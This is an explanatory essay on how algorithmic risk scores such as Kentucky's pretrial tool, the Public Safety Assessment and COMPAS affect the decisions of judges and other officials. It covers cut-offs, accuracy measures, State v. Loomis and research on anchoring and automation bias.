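# How algorithmic risk scores change the decisions of judges, caseworkers and other officials

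## What a risk score is and where it enters an official's decision

A risk score is a number, computed from recorded facts about a person, that estimates the chance of a specific outcome, such as a defendant missing a court date or someone on parole committing another crime. Courts, child protection agencies, immigration authorities and other public bodies give these scores to the frontline officials who decide individual cases, such as judges, caseworkers and officers. These officials normally still make the final decision. The practice is now common in American criminal courts. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Pretrial Assessment Tools* (2023), close to two-thirds of jurisdictions in a 2019 survey used a scoring tool to help decide what happens to people between arrest and trial.

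How officials use a risk score depends partly on what accompanies it and partly on what they could lose if the case goes wrong. An ordinary bail decision shows where both factors matter.

### A bail call in Kentucky

In Kentucky in the spring of 2011, a pretrial services officer (an administrative employee of the courts) interviewed people after police had arrested them and booked them into jail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025) describes how the officer scored each defendant using twelve yes-or-no questions, each worth a fixed number of points. A new charge while an earlier case was pending added seven points. A past failure to appear in court on a felony or misdemeanor, a prior misdemeanor conviction, and the lack of a verified local address where the defendant had lived for the past year each added two. The officer then labeled the total, which could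 range from 0 to 24, as "low" (0 to 5), "moderate" (6 to 13) or "high" (14 to 24).

Within 24 hours of the booking, the officer telephoned a judge. Kentucky has handled these decisions by phone since 1976 because in-person hearings would mean long journeys in sparsely populated parts of the state. The defendant is not on the line, and no prosecutor has reviewed the charge. Albright listened to eight sample calls that were on the state's pretrial website in 2019. They covered the defendant's name and age, the risk information, the list of charges and a description of the incident with quotations from the police report. After a few minutes, the judge decides whether to require money bail, which is money the defendant must post to leave jail.

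In 2011, the judge heard only the risk category, not the point total. An imaginary defendant with a pending case (7 points), a misdemeanor conviction (2), a missed court date (2) and no verified address (2) would have 13 points, and the judge would hear "moderate". The judge would hear the same word for a defendant with 6 points. If the officer also failed to verify that the first defendant had a job or some other means of support, the total would rise to 14 and the judge would hear "high". The two points for an unverified address could also depend on who answered the phone, because the officer needed confirmation from at least five people reached through the defendant's cell phone.

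The risk score is the total. The officer sorts this score into a band before the judge hears it, and the word for that band is the risk level.

On June 8, 2011, a state law, House Bill 463, added recommendations. A recommendation is an action that a rule attaches to a score or level. The law recommended release without money bail for defendants at the low or moderate level and made no recommendation for those at the high level. It also required officers and judges to include the risk level in the call, which had been optional, but did not change the questions, points or bands. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give a brief reason, such as "flight risk". An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation, or from what the score implies where no recommendation exists. Adherence is the share of cases in which the official's decision matches the recommendation.

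### Who picks the cut-off

Albright orders arrangements like these by how much they rely on the algorithm. In the least reliant, the official gets no score. In the next, the official gets only a score, which is roughly what Kentucky judges had in the spring of 2011. The official may also get a recommendation with the score, as in Kentucky after June 2011. In the most reliant, a binding rule converts the score into an outcome, and no official decides the individual case.

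Much of the optimism about these tools comes from comparing the two ends of that line. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) simulated a system in which an algorithm alone chose who would wait for trial in jail. According to the summary in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's *Man and Machine* (2026), the algorithm could have cut crime before trial (which the study measured mainly as missed court dates) by up to 24.7 percent, or jailing by up to 41.9 percent. Those gains come from replacing the judge, but most real courts are in the middle of the line, where the judge still decides. There, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that the tools have modest effects at most and that judges often override them.

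A risk score ranks people by risk, but turning that ranking into a recommendation also requires a decision about how many people to detain, which no data set can provide. In some services that question hardly arises. An agency that ranks homeless people by need, for example, has a fixed number of homes to hand out. Judges have no such limit and can require money bail from nearly everyone or hardly anyone.

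Kentucky could have kept the same twelve questions and the same points but chosen a different cut-off for recommending release without money bail. About 90 percent of cases fell in the low or moderate bands, yet before the law judges had released only 32 percent of defendants without money bail. To match that practice, Albright calculates, the recommendation would have had to cover scores below 4. A cut-off of 2 would have asked judges to use money bail more than they already did. The state wanted fewer people in its jails, so it applied the recommendation to scores below 14, and judges did set money bail less often afterwards.

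Where to set the bands is also a choice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat it as a normative question whether a 35 percent chance of reoffending should count as high, and whether the cutoff should be lower for violent crimes. A lower cutoff means that more people who would have done no harm are labeled "high", while a higher one means that more people who will go on to offend are labeled "moderate". Kentucky had changed its own cutoff only months earlier, in March 2011, when it raised the start of the high band from 13 to 14, dropped a question and changed the points for seven answers. An outside evaluation, Austin, Ocker and Bhati's *Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument Validation* (2010), had tested an older, thirteen-question version of the tool. The judge could not tell any of this from the label.

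### The Public Safety Assessment

In July 2013 Kentucky replaced its own tool with the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, now one of the most prominent instruments in American courts. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (today Arnold Ventures) hired two researchers, Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp, to build it. According to a Stanford Law School factsheet (2019), they started with 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions and used about 750,000, those in which the defendant was released at some point before trial. Interview answers did not improve the predictions, so the PSA does not use them.

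The Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts: the person's age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, prior misdemeanor convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Different combinations of these facts produce three scores, for failure to appear in court, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. The developers decided how many points each fact adds by using logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much each fact raises the odds of an outcome, and then rounded the results to make scoring easier.

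Anyone can work out a score by hand with the tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). On the new-arrest scale, a 22-year-old with a pending charge and one prior misdemeanor conviction gets 2 points for age, 3 for the pending charge and 1 for the conviction. The total of 6 points converts to a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. A 23-year-old with the same record gets 4 points and a score of 3. In the developers' data, 30 percent of the people at score 4 and 23 percent of those at score 3 had new criminal activity before trial.

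For violence, the judge sees only a yes-or-no "violence flag", which is a yes at 4 points or more. The word "violence" may suggest a much higher risk than the data support. In the developers' data, 4.3 percent of people at the lowest score that now triggers the flag had new violent criminal activity on record before trial, as did 11.1 percent of those at the highest score.

Before a court system starts using the PSA, local officials must write a Release Conditions Matrix, a table that matches scores to conditions of release. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* describes the matrix as local policy. Two counties can therefore compute the same scores for a defendant and recommend different conditions.

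### How well such tools predict

Researchers usually report the accuracy of these tools as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen released person who missed court or was rearrested before trial had a higher score than a randomly chosen released person who did neither, with a tie counting as half (R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* gives a similar explanation). Tossing a coin would give 0.5, and a perfect tool would give 1. *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed eleven studies of six pretrial instruments and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Later checks of the PSA in one Georgia county and two in Washington State mostly found slightly lower values, between 0.61 and 0.68, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Research*.

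An AUC measures how well a tool ranks people by risk. It doesn't give the chance that a particular high scorer will fail, which is presumably what a judge wants to know. Failure rates at each score are more useful for that. Among people on pretrial release in New Jersey in 2018, prosecutors or police brought new charges against 9 percent of those with the lowest new-arrest score and 53 percent of those with the highest. That difference is large enough that a judge should consider it, even though nearly half of the people with the highest score had no new charge.

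People who know this evidence well disagree about whether the tools are good enough. The Pretrial Justice Institute, an advocacy group that once promoted them, turned against them in 2020 and called their results "very weak guesses about the future". Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, reply that the tools should be compared with judges' own estimates rather than with perfection, because judges will estimate risk with or without a tool, usually within a few minutes and from a stack of documents. That is the right comparison, but it favors the tools less clearly than they suggest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that studies of tools against human judgment give mixed results. Risk scores therefore give officials real information but are still wrong about many people.

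### Errors that show and errors that don't

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial can make two kinds of mistake. One is to release someone who then commits a violent crime. This is a visible error, a mistake that later events expose, because there is a victim, an arrest, and perhaps a news story naming the judge. The other is to detain someone who would have come to court and harmed nobody. That mistake is just as real but usually invisible, because the detained defendant has no chance to show how they would have behaved if released.

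In 2018, a judge in Fayette County, Kentucky, set a man's bail at $7,500. The man couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). Nobody can find out whether he would have turned up without the bail. McKay notes that even a few days in jail can make someone lose a job, and that people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

Serious visible errors are rare relative to the number of decisions. According to Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, police typically rearrest less than 1 to 3 percent of released people for a violent crime before trial. Invisible errors can't be counted, though there are hints that they may be common. In Fulton County, Georgia, judges held 13,965 people for the whole period before trial in 2017 and 2018, and nearly 40 percent of them had one of the two lowest scores for failure to appear. Judges may have had other reasons to hold these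 people, so the figure is not a count of mistakes.

Researchers face the same gap, which they call the selective label problem, because they can observe outcomes only for people whom judges released. The PSA's developers therefore had to leave detained defendants out of their data.

Money bail gives the judge some extra protection from blame. In Albright's model of the decision, judges are blamed only for leniency. If the judge requires money bail and the defendant pays, gets out and commits a crime, the judge bears no blame because the harsh choice now looks correct. An official's error cost is what they expect to suffer if a decision turns out badly, whether criticism, discipline or a lost election.

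### What a score can change

Albright's model treats the bail decision as a comparison of two expected costs. Rearranged slightly, it has the judge demand money bail when

P(m) × c(m) > P(d) × c(d)

Here P(m) is the chance that the defendant, released without money bail, will miss court or be rearrested, and c(m) is the cost to the judge if that happens. P(d) is the chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail, and c(d) is the cost to the judge if it does.

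Suppose, using invented numbers, that money bail always means jail, so that P(d) is 1, and that a visible error is five times as bad for the judge as a detention. The judge will then demand money from anyone whose risk looks higher than 20 percent. A defendant whom the judge puts at 25 percent stays in jail. If a score lowers the judge's estimate to 15 percent, the defendant goes home. But the defendant also goes home if the judge learns nothing new about them and the estimate stays at 25 percent, but a visible error becomes only three times as bad as a detention, because the threshold then rises to 33 percent.

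Albright counts only damage to the judge's reputation on both sides of the comparison. This simplification is useful but narrow, because officials also care about the purposes of their work. The legal aim of bail is to secure court appearance and public safety with the lowest bail that will do it, so the judge has to weigh risk against the defendant's liberty. A judge passing sentence must also consider retribution and deterrence. In the example, a judge who began to mind each detention one and a half times as much, out of concern for the defendant's job and family, would move the line from 20 to 30 percent even if the risk estimate and the fear of blame stayed the same.

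A decision of this kind therefore depends on the official's estimate of the risk, the weight they give it against other aims, and what they expect to happen if they are wrong. A score can change all three. It can shift the estimate, as its designers intend. It can also make danger weigh more heavily, because it puts a number on danger but not on other considerations, such as the defendant's job. And it can change what the official expects to be blamed for, because a newspaper or supervisor sees releasing someone labeled "high" risk differently from releasing the same person with no label.

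These effects are hard to tell apart. If judges detain more people after scores are introduced, they may think defendants are more dangerous, care more about danger, or worry more about news coverage, and the court's records will look the same in each case. Researchers can learn a lot from Kentucky, which introduced a new recommendation in June 2011. Most judges there already knew the risk levels, so they could learn little about any defendant from the recommendation, yet their decisions changed.

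## Why a number is taken as objective evidence

When a judge hears that a defendant is "high risk," that label depends on other people's decisions about what to predict, whose records to use and where to set the cutoff. Yet it tends to sound like a fact about the defendant, more like a blood pressure reading than a colleague's opinion. This matters because officials have less reason to question a measurement than an opinion.

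### Numbers and distrust

In *Trust in Numbers*, first published in 1995, the historian Theodore Porter (2020) asks why quantitative methods have so much prestige. His answer in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) is that people insist on impersonal rules when they don't trust each other. An official whom outsiders suspect of favoritism can't defend a decision by saying that it seemed best, but a calculation that anyone could repeat is much easier to defend. The more usual explanation is that quantitative methods worked in the natural sciences and other fields copied them.

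One of Porter's main examples is the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. The members of Congress who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and asked few hard questions about its figures. A 1936 flood control act required the Corps to find that a project's benefits exceeded its costs before building it. Electric utilities saw public dams as unfair competition, and railroads saw canals the same way, so both sent people to the hearings to attack the Corps's numbers. They rarely won, but the Corps had to explain its sampling methods, freight forecasts and assumptions about interest rates.

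Rival agencies caused more trouble. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California, and a presidential directive made the choice depend on whether the dam would do more for flood control or for irrigation. The agencies measured benefits differently and reached contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. To prevent another one, the government moved toward uniform methods and recruited academic economists to apply them. The agencies lost some of their freedom to plan, but they could now say that the rules had produced the answer.

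Porter calls this ideal mechanical objectivity. A conclusion is objective in this sense if it follows from fixed rules that leave no room for the preferences of the person applying them. It can still be false, because an impersonal rule can give the wrong answer every time. British actuaries made this objection in the nineteenth century. According to Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024), which quotes Porter's book, they told parliamentary committees that uniform rules of calculation might yield "uniform errors" and that a sound insurance company depended on judgment. Leading American accountants made a similar case in the 1920s and 1930s, but they largely lost because regulators feared that investors would stop believing accounts that relied on an accountant's opinion.

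Porter treats the freedom to use discretion as the mark of an elite and reliance on calculation as a sign of weakness. If that is right, officials with the least standing should rely on scores the most. That describes a pretrial officer or a child protection caseworker better than a judge, whose job is to exercise discretion, and many judges do doubt the scores they receive. But a bail judge who decides in a few minutes, and who may be publicly blamed if a release goes badly, shares some of the Corps' need for protection from criticism. Porter's history is good evidence about why institutions adopt calculations, but weaker evidence about what an individual judge believes on hearing the result.

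### Putting unlike things on one scale

A score also requires what sociologists call commensuration, which means comparing different things by a common measure. Kentucky's tool, for example, gave a missed court date and an unverified address the same number of points, so the two became interchangeable once the officer added up the score. It also gave the same points to someone who skipped court to avoid a trial and someone who missed court because they missed the bus.

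Courts have good reason to rely on numbers, because they can't treat thousands of defendants consistently without some way of comparing them. In Triple Canopy's interview *The Greatest Number*, Porter says that following rules enforces a kind of equality, because nobody gets special treatment. His interviewer raises a drawback that the book also discusses, the "moral distance" between an analyst who works with totals and the people behind them. Some distance can exist without a score, as when a Kentucky judge decides by phone without hearing from the defendant.

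Commensuration also affects which facts influence the decision. A fact that earns no points, such as a sick child at home, does not change the total. A judge can still consider it, but only by weighing a description of someone's circumstances against a numerical score.

### The choices inside a score

The developers of a score first have to choose an outcome to predict. Officials want to know whether a person will commit a crime, but databases record only what police and courts did, so developers usually use rearrest as a substitute. A burglar who is never caught then counts as a success, and a person arrested by mistake counts as a failure. If police patrol one neighborhood more heavily than another, two people who behave identically can end up with different records. This can affect the score twice, because arrests are often both the outcome it predicts and part of the criminal history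 used to calculate it.

The outcome a model predicts can be even further from what officials care about. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, describe a selective American university whose admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. The score came from a model trained on the university's past decisions to predict whether the university would admit the applicant. A 9 meant that the applicant resembled people whom earlier officers had admitted, but an officer might easily take it as a sign of talent.

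Next, the developers choose the data. Lee and colleagues built two versions of the admissions model with the same method and the same kinds of facts. They trained one on applicants from the 2020–21 cycle and the other on that cycle and the one before. The two were about equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.82 on a later group of applicants. Yet they gave different scores to 73.2 percent of the applicants in the study, and the average gap across all applicants was about one and a half points on the ten-point scale. An applicant could therefore get a 5 instead of a 7 only because the developers included an extra year of records.

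The developers also decide how much each fact counts. The points in the Public Safety Assessment are public, so a defense lawyer can look them up. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) explains in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* that the company behind COMPAS, a tool that Wisconsin's corrections department adopted in 2012, treats its weights as a trade secret. Finally, someone chooses the cut-offs and the names of the risk bands. When Kentucky raised its cut-off for "high", some defendants moved from "high" to "moderate".

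A developer may have a sensible reason for each of these choices and may write it down in a technical report, but the judge receives only a one-word rating. Porter makes the same point about accountants, whose work looks like routine computation and so hides the many judgments they make.

### What the word "high" adds and leaves out

Suppose that a county releases 1,000 defendants before trial and follows them until their cases end. The numbers are invented.

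| Risk level | People released | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Share rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 60 | 540 | 10% |
| Moderate | 300 | 60 | 240 | 20% |
| High | 100 | 35 | 65 | 35% |

The tool works reasonably well here. People in the high band are three and a half times as likely to be rearrested as people in the low band, and a judge should want to know that. But 65 of the 100 people labeled "high" were not rearrested, and 120 of the 155 people who were rearrested came from the other two bands.

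A judge who hears only "high risk" doesn't learn that 35 of every 100 defendants with that label were rearrested, or that the figure counts arrests for any offense. If 5 of those 35 arrests were for violent crimes, 95 of the 100 defendants had no violent arrest, but the judge couldn't tell that from the label.

The label "high" also adds a judgment to the number. People can disagree about whether 35 percent is large enough to justify jail, but "high" settles that question without argument by implying that the risk is more than it should be. The label can also stay the same when the rearrest rate behind it changes. Suppose the county lowers its cut-off and moves 100 people, 25 of whom were rearrested, from the moderate band into the high one. The high band now has 200 people, and its rearrest rate has fallen from 35 to 30 percent. The 100 people who moved are exactly as dangerous as before,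 but judges will now hear that they are high risk.

Scores from 1 to 10 can mislead officials in a similar way. Many of them are ranks, so a 10 does not necessarily mean that an outcome is nearly certain. In the admissions study, a 10 meant that an applicant was in roughly the top tenth, but the university admitted only 5.44 percent of all applicants. Even if every admitted student had scored a 10, only a little over half of the applicants with that score could have gotten in.

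### Whether people trust algorithmic advice more

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested whether people rely more on advice when they think an algorithm produced it. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and then guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below his actual weight. Some read that it came from an algorithm, and others read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were accurate, because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

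The researchers measured how far people moved toward the advice, as a share of the distance between their first guess and the advice. Someone who guessed 143 pounds, was advised 163 and changed to 153 would score 0.5. The average was 0.45 when the advice came from "an algorithm" and 0.30 when it came from people. The researchers found similar gaps when participants predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how much one stranger would like another (0.38 against 0.26). Participants knew almost nothing about how the algorithm worked, so the word "algorithm" itself seems to have given the advice some authority.

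The team asked 119 researchers, recruited largely through a professional society for the study of judgment, to predict the result of the experiment on attraction, and on average they wrongly expected people to prefer human advice. They had some reason to expect this, because in 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had reported that people who saw an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to choose it, even over a less accurate human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues argue that the two findings are compatible, because people in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the algorithm fail either preferred it or were indifferent.

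If people distrust an algorithm because they see it make mistakes, judges would probably lose faith in low scores faster than in high ones. Wrongly low scores tend to lead to visible errors, while the errors that follow wrongly high scores usually go unseen. None of these experiments tested whether judges react this way.

The preference for algorithms also may not extend to officials. When participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88 percent chose the algorithm's over another participant's, but only 66 percent chose it over their own. In the last main experiment, 70 national security professionals and 301 members of the public made forecasts. The professionals heavily discounted advice from both people and algorithms, and discounting the algorithm's advice made them less accurate than the public. Judges are probably more like the professionals, and deciding whether someone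 goes to jail is very different from guessing weights for a chance to win $10.

### The admissions experiment

The admissions study is closer to a real official decision. For each of 19,545 applicants in the 2021–22 cycle, Lee and colleagues computed a score from both models and randomly chose which score the admissions officers saw. The officers saw no sign that another model might give a different score. The experiment therefore tested whether an arbitrary part of the score, the part that depended on which years of data the developers had used, changed who got in. It didn't test whether a warning about uncertainty makes experts more careful.

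The displayed score had little detectable effect on admissions. Of the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4 percent when officers saw the higher score and about 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one. If the displayed score made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

The result is not very reassuring, because Lee and colleagues can rule out only effects larger than about one percentage point. When 4 in 100 applicants get in, one point is a quarter of an applicant's chances. In 45 percent of the disagreements, the two scores were just one step apart. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether officers ignored the scores or used them while discounting small differences. They take the steady rise in admission rates with the displayed score as a sign that the scores mattered. This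 is weak evidence, because a model trained to imitate past admissions decisions would show the same pattern even if no officer looked at its scores.

The setting also mattered. The university presented the score as a rough guide to where officers should direct their attention, with no recommendation or cut-off, and the officers also had essays and recommendation letters. The study is evidence that experienced people with plenty of other information can avoid giving a number too much weight, but a judge on a bail call has much less information besides the score.

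### State v. Loomis

The case of Eric Loomis required the Wisconsin Supreme Court to decide how much a judge may trust a risk score. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a background report with a COMPAS assessment attached. The assessment showed high risk on all three of its scales, which ran from 1 to 10 and covered pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending.

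The report warned that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison, but the prosecutor still used them to argue about the sentence. The judge told Loomis that the assessment had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community" and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled six years of confinement and five years of supervision.

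According to the report, COMPAS compares a person with a group of people who have similar histories, and does not predict how likely that person is to reoffend. The judge nevertheless presented the group comparison as a description of Loomis himself.

Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of a score whose weights were secret, and that a sentence based on group data was not an individual sentence. In July 2016 the court ruled against him. Bradley reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his COMPAS report, such as the entry for 12 previous arrests, and could argue that other information showed the scores were wrong. This answers only part of his complaint, because he could correct a mistaken number of arrests but had no way to question how much an arrest counted.

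The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide the severity of a sentence or whether to imprison someone, and from treating a score as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. Any background report with a COMPAS assessment must also carry a written caution that the weights are secret, that the tool compares defendants with a national sample and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, that some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk, and that such tools need constant monitoring and updating. Researchers later tested the effect of this caution. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, agreed with the ruling but added that judges who consider a score must explain their reasoning meaningfully on the record.

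These warnings are fair, but it is hard to see what a judge should do with them, because the judge can't tell from any of the four how far to discount the score or what rate of reoffending the word "high" refers to.

The court was also reassured that the score had not decided the case, because the sentencing judge had said that he used it only to corroborate his findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. Nobody can check that claim, and probably even the judge can't be sure of it. Even if it is true, the score was still useful because it added the support of an impersonal calculation to a decision he had reached on other grounds. The Army engineers wanted much the same from their cost-benefit ratios.

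### Intuition is no more neutral

The best defense of the ruling is that judges without scores would have to rely more on intuition. In an earlier case, *State v. Gallion*, the same court warned against conclusions about human nature that "seem to be intuitively correct at the moment". Bradley adds that a judge's intuition or a correctional officer's standard practice has often settled questions such as whether to require treatment and how long supervision should last.

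This argument is strong because every hidden choice in a score is one that a judge also makes. Judges have their own idea of what counts as failure, past cases they remember, a sense of which facts matter most and a point at which the risk becomes too great. The remembered cases are likely to be a worse sample than any developer would use, because releases that ended in disaster are easier to recall than the many that ended without incident. Logg and colleagues cite a long line of research in which even simple formulas predicted more accurately than individual experts, although the evidence from courts is more mixed.

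So nobody should prefer intuition because they think it is neutral. But a badly chosen weight in a statewide tool affects every defendant with the same facts, as the British actuaries feared, while a judge with strange ideas about risk harms only the defendants in one courtroom. On the other hand, outsiders can examine a published formula and the state can correct it, as Kentucky did when it changed its points in 2011, which nobody can do with a judge's intuition. COMPAS lacks much of this advantage because its weights are secret.

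The argument that judges need better information than their intuition provides is a reason to tell them that 35 of 100 people in a defendant's risk band were rearrested and 65 were not. Courts tend to replace those numbers with the word "high", which the argument does not justify.

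## How a score anchors an official's own estimate

Officials who see a risk score before judging a case tend to make estimates closer to that score than they would have made without it. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. It is one reason to doubt the sentencing judge's assurance in State v. Loomis that the score had not changed the sentence.

In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people spin a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They then asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. The average guess was 25 percent after a 10 and 45 percent after a 65, even though the wheel was obviously irrelevant to the question.

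### Measuring the pull

Researchers often report the size of the effect as an anchoring index:

anchoring index = (average estimate of the high-anchor group − average estimate of the low-anchor group) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

On the wheel, the guesses differed by 20 points and the anchors by 55, so the index was 36 percent.

Suppose that 100 judges read the same file and rate the defendant's risk from 1 to 10. Half of them see a risk score of 2 and give an average rating of 4. The other half see a score of 8 and give an average rating of 7. The average ratings differ by 3 points and the scores by 6, so the anchoring index is 50 percent. An index of zero would mean the score made no difference, and 100 percent would mean the ratings moved as far as the scores did.

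The index doesn't show whether the low or the high score changed ratings more. If judges who saw no score rated this defendant at 5, the low score moved ratings by one point and the high score moved them by two. Judges who fear visible errors might well react more strongly to high scores, but researchers can detect this only if they include a group that sees no score.

The index also doesn't show whether anyone's decision changed. Suppose every judge gave exactly their group's average rating. If they detain people they rate at 6 or above, the score they saw determines whether they detain the defendant, but if the cutoff is 8, they release him whichever score they saw.

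### Why a number pulls an estimate

Tversky and Kahneman themselves attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start from the number, move away from it because it seems wrong, and stop too early. A judge who sees a score of 8 might think it too high for someone with a steady job, move down, and stop at 6 because 6 is no longer clearly wrong. The same judge, starting from a 2, might move up and stop at 4.

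This explanation makes little sense when the number already looks plausible, as most risk scores probably do, because there is then no reason to adjust. Englich (2006) points this out in *Blind or Biased?*, a review of anchoring in courts. The theory also suggests that people should adjust further when warned about the effect, but this has not held up well. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replication studies, lists two attempts to repeat influential experiments by Epley and Gilovich. One found evidence against warnings changing how far people adjust from a starting point they came up with themselves. The other again found robust anchoring, but warnings, distraction and a taste for hard thinking did not alter it.

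Englich prefers a memory-based explanation called selective accessibility. To decide whether a number is too high or too low, people first consider whether it could be right, which brings to mind facts that fit it. A judge who sees an 8 thinks of the pending charge and the missed court date, while a judge who sees a 2 for the same defendant thinks of the job and the sister who has offered to drive the defendant to court. Each judge then makes an estimate from the facts that come to mind most easily.

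Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested this idea with legal professionals who had just thrown dice to set a prosecutor's sentencing demand in a shoplifting case. Before choosing a sentence, the participants sorted words as incriminating or exculpatory. Those whose dice had set a high demand recognized the incriminating words faster than those whose dice had set a low one. If risk scores work the same way, a score could influence both a judge's estimate and the reasons the judge gives for a decision, and those reasons would look like independent support for the score.

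A rival theory, scale distortion, holds that the number changes how people use the rating scale but not what they believe. Two judges could agree about how dangerous a defendant is, yet one might rate that danger a 6 after seeing a score of 8 and the other a 4 after seeing a score of 2. This would be less worrying, because the score would change what judges write on a form without necessarily changing who goes to jail. According to *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021), the evidence favors neither theory, and each may explain some cases.

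### Sensible updating and automation bias

Officials are often right to move toward a score. Suppose a bail judge puts a defendant's risk of rearrest at 20 percent and then learns that a well-tested tool puts it at 40 percent. If the judge thinks the tool is about as reliable as their own judgment, 30 percent is a reasonable new estimate. That is halfway to the score, so a group of judges who all did this would have an anchoring index of 50 percent without anyone making a mistake.

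Anchoring is a bias only when a number moves the official's estimate further than is justified. A number from a wheel of fortune should carry no weight, so any movement toward it is too much. How much weight a risk score should carry depends on how well the tool and the official each predict, and on whether the official has already counted the same facts. A judge who has already raised their estimate because of a pending charge should not treat a score that includes this charge as a separate reason for alarm.

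Automation bias is a different problem, in which people follow an automated output despite available information that it is wrong, or fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. For example, a man might get a low score because the database is missing a recent violent conviction that appears in his file. A judge who reads about the conviction but releases him because the score is low shows automation bias. So does a judge who never looks for violent convictions because no warning appeared.

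A third judge notices the mistake, rejects the score and makes a fresh estimate. This judge has avoided automation bias but may still be anchored by the score, making a lower estimate than they would have made without seeing it. Teaching officials to spot wrong scores, as some child protection workers have done, would not help this judge, who has already spotted the error.

### The COMPAS experiments

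Vaccaro and Waldo (2019) tested whether real risk scores help people predict crime and whether altered scores mislead them. They used COMPAS, the tool in Loomis's case, and the records of 40 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, picked at random from the Black and white defendants in a larger data set. They left out cannabis cases because pilot participants were confused about whether cannabis was legal. Participants read a short paragraph about each defendant's race, sex, age, charge and criminal record, then rated the defendant's risk and predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years.

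For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 225 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each earned $1, plus $2 if more than 65 percent of their predictions were right. There were three groups of 75:

| What participants saw | Share of predictions that were right |
|---|---|
| The description only | 54.2% |
| The description and the COMPAS score | 51.0% |
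| The description, the score and a written caution | 53.5% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. If the score had no effect on accuracy, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between the top two rows about one time in seven. COMPAS itself was right 65.0 percent of the time, so people who were shown a forecast better than their own failed to benefit from it.

The caution was a single sentence, based on the Loomis ruling's warning about minority offenders. When the researchers asked participants how they had used the scores, nobody mentioned the caution. That is discouraging for Wisconsin's caution, but it isn't a full test, because the court also required three other warnings. Accuracy is also an odd way to judge a caution, because a warning could make people rely less on a score without making their predictions any better or worse.

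In the second experiment, Vaccaro and Waldo showed one group each defendant's real score lowered by 3, to a minimum of 0, and showed another group the real score raised by 3, to a maximum of 10. The group that saw lowered scores gave the 40 defendants an average rating of 3.88, while the group that saw raised scores gave the same defendants an average of 5.96. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

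Vaccaro and Waldo describe the ratings in the low-score group as 42.3 percent lower than those in the high-score group, but that figure is the gap of 2.08 points divided by the midpoint of the two averages. Dividing the gap by the high-score group's average gives 35 percent.

They also report an average anchoring index of 56.71 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the 2.08-point difference between the two averages. For any defendant with a real score from 3 to 7, the altered scores were 6 points apart, and 2.08 divided by 6 is 35 percent. The altered scores were closer together only near the ends of the scale, where they hit the limits of 0 and 10. An index of 57 percent is possible only if most of the effect came from defendants with real scores of 1, 9 or 10, which would be odd in a random sample. It is safer to say that people's estimates moved about two points when the score moved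 by up to six.

Vaccaro and Waldo conclude that the scores act as anchors and bias human decisions. The experiment supports the claim about anchoring better than the claim about bias. Participants believed they were seeing real COMPAS scores, and in the first experiment real scores were more accurate than people's own predictions. Given what they had been told, moving two points toward the score was reasonable, and perhaps they should have moved further. To show that a number influences people irrationally, researchers have to use one that people know is worthless.

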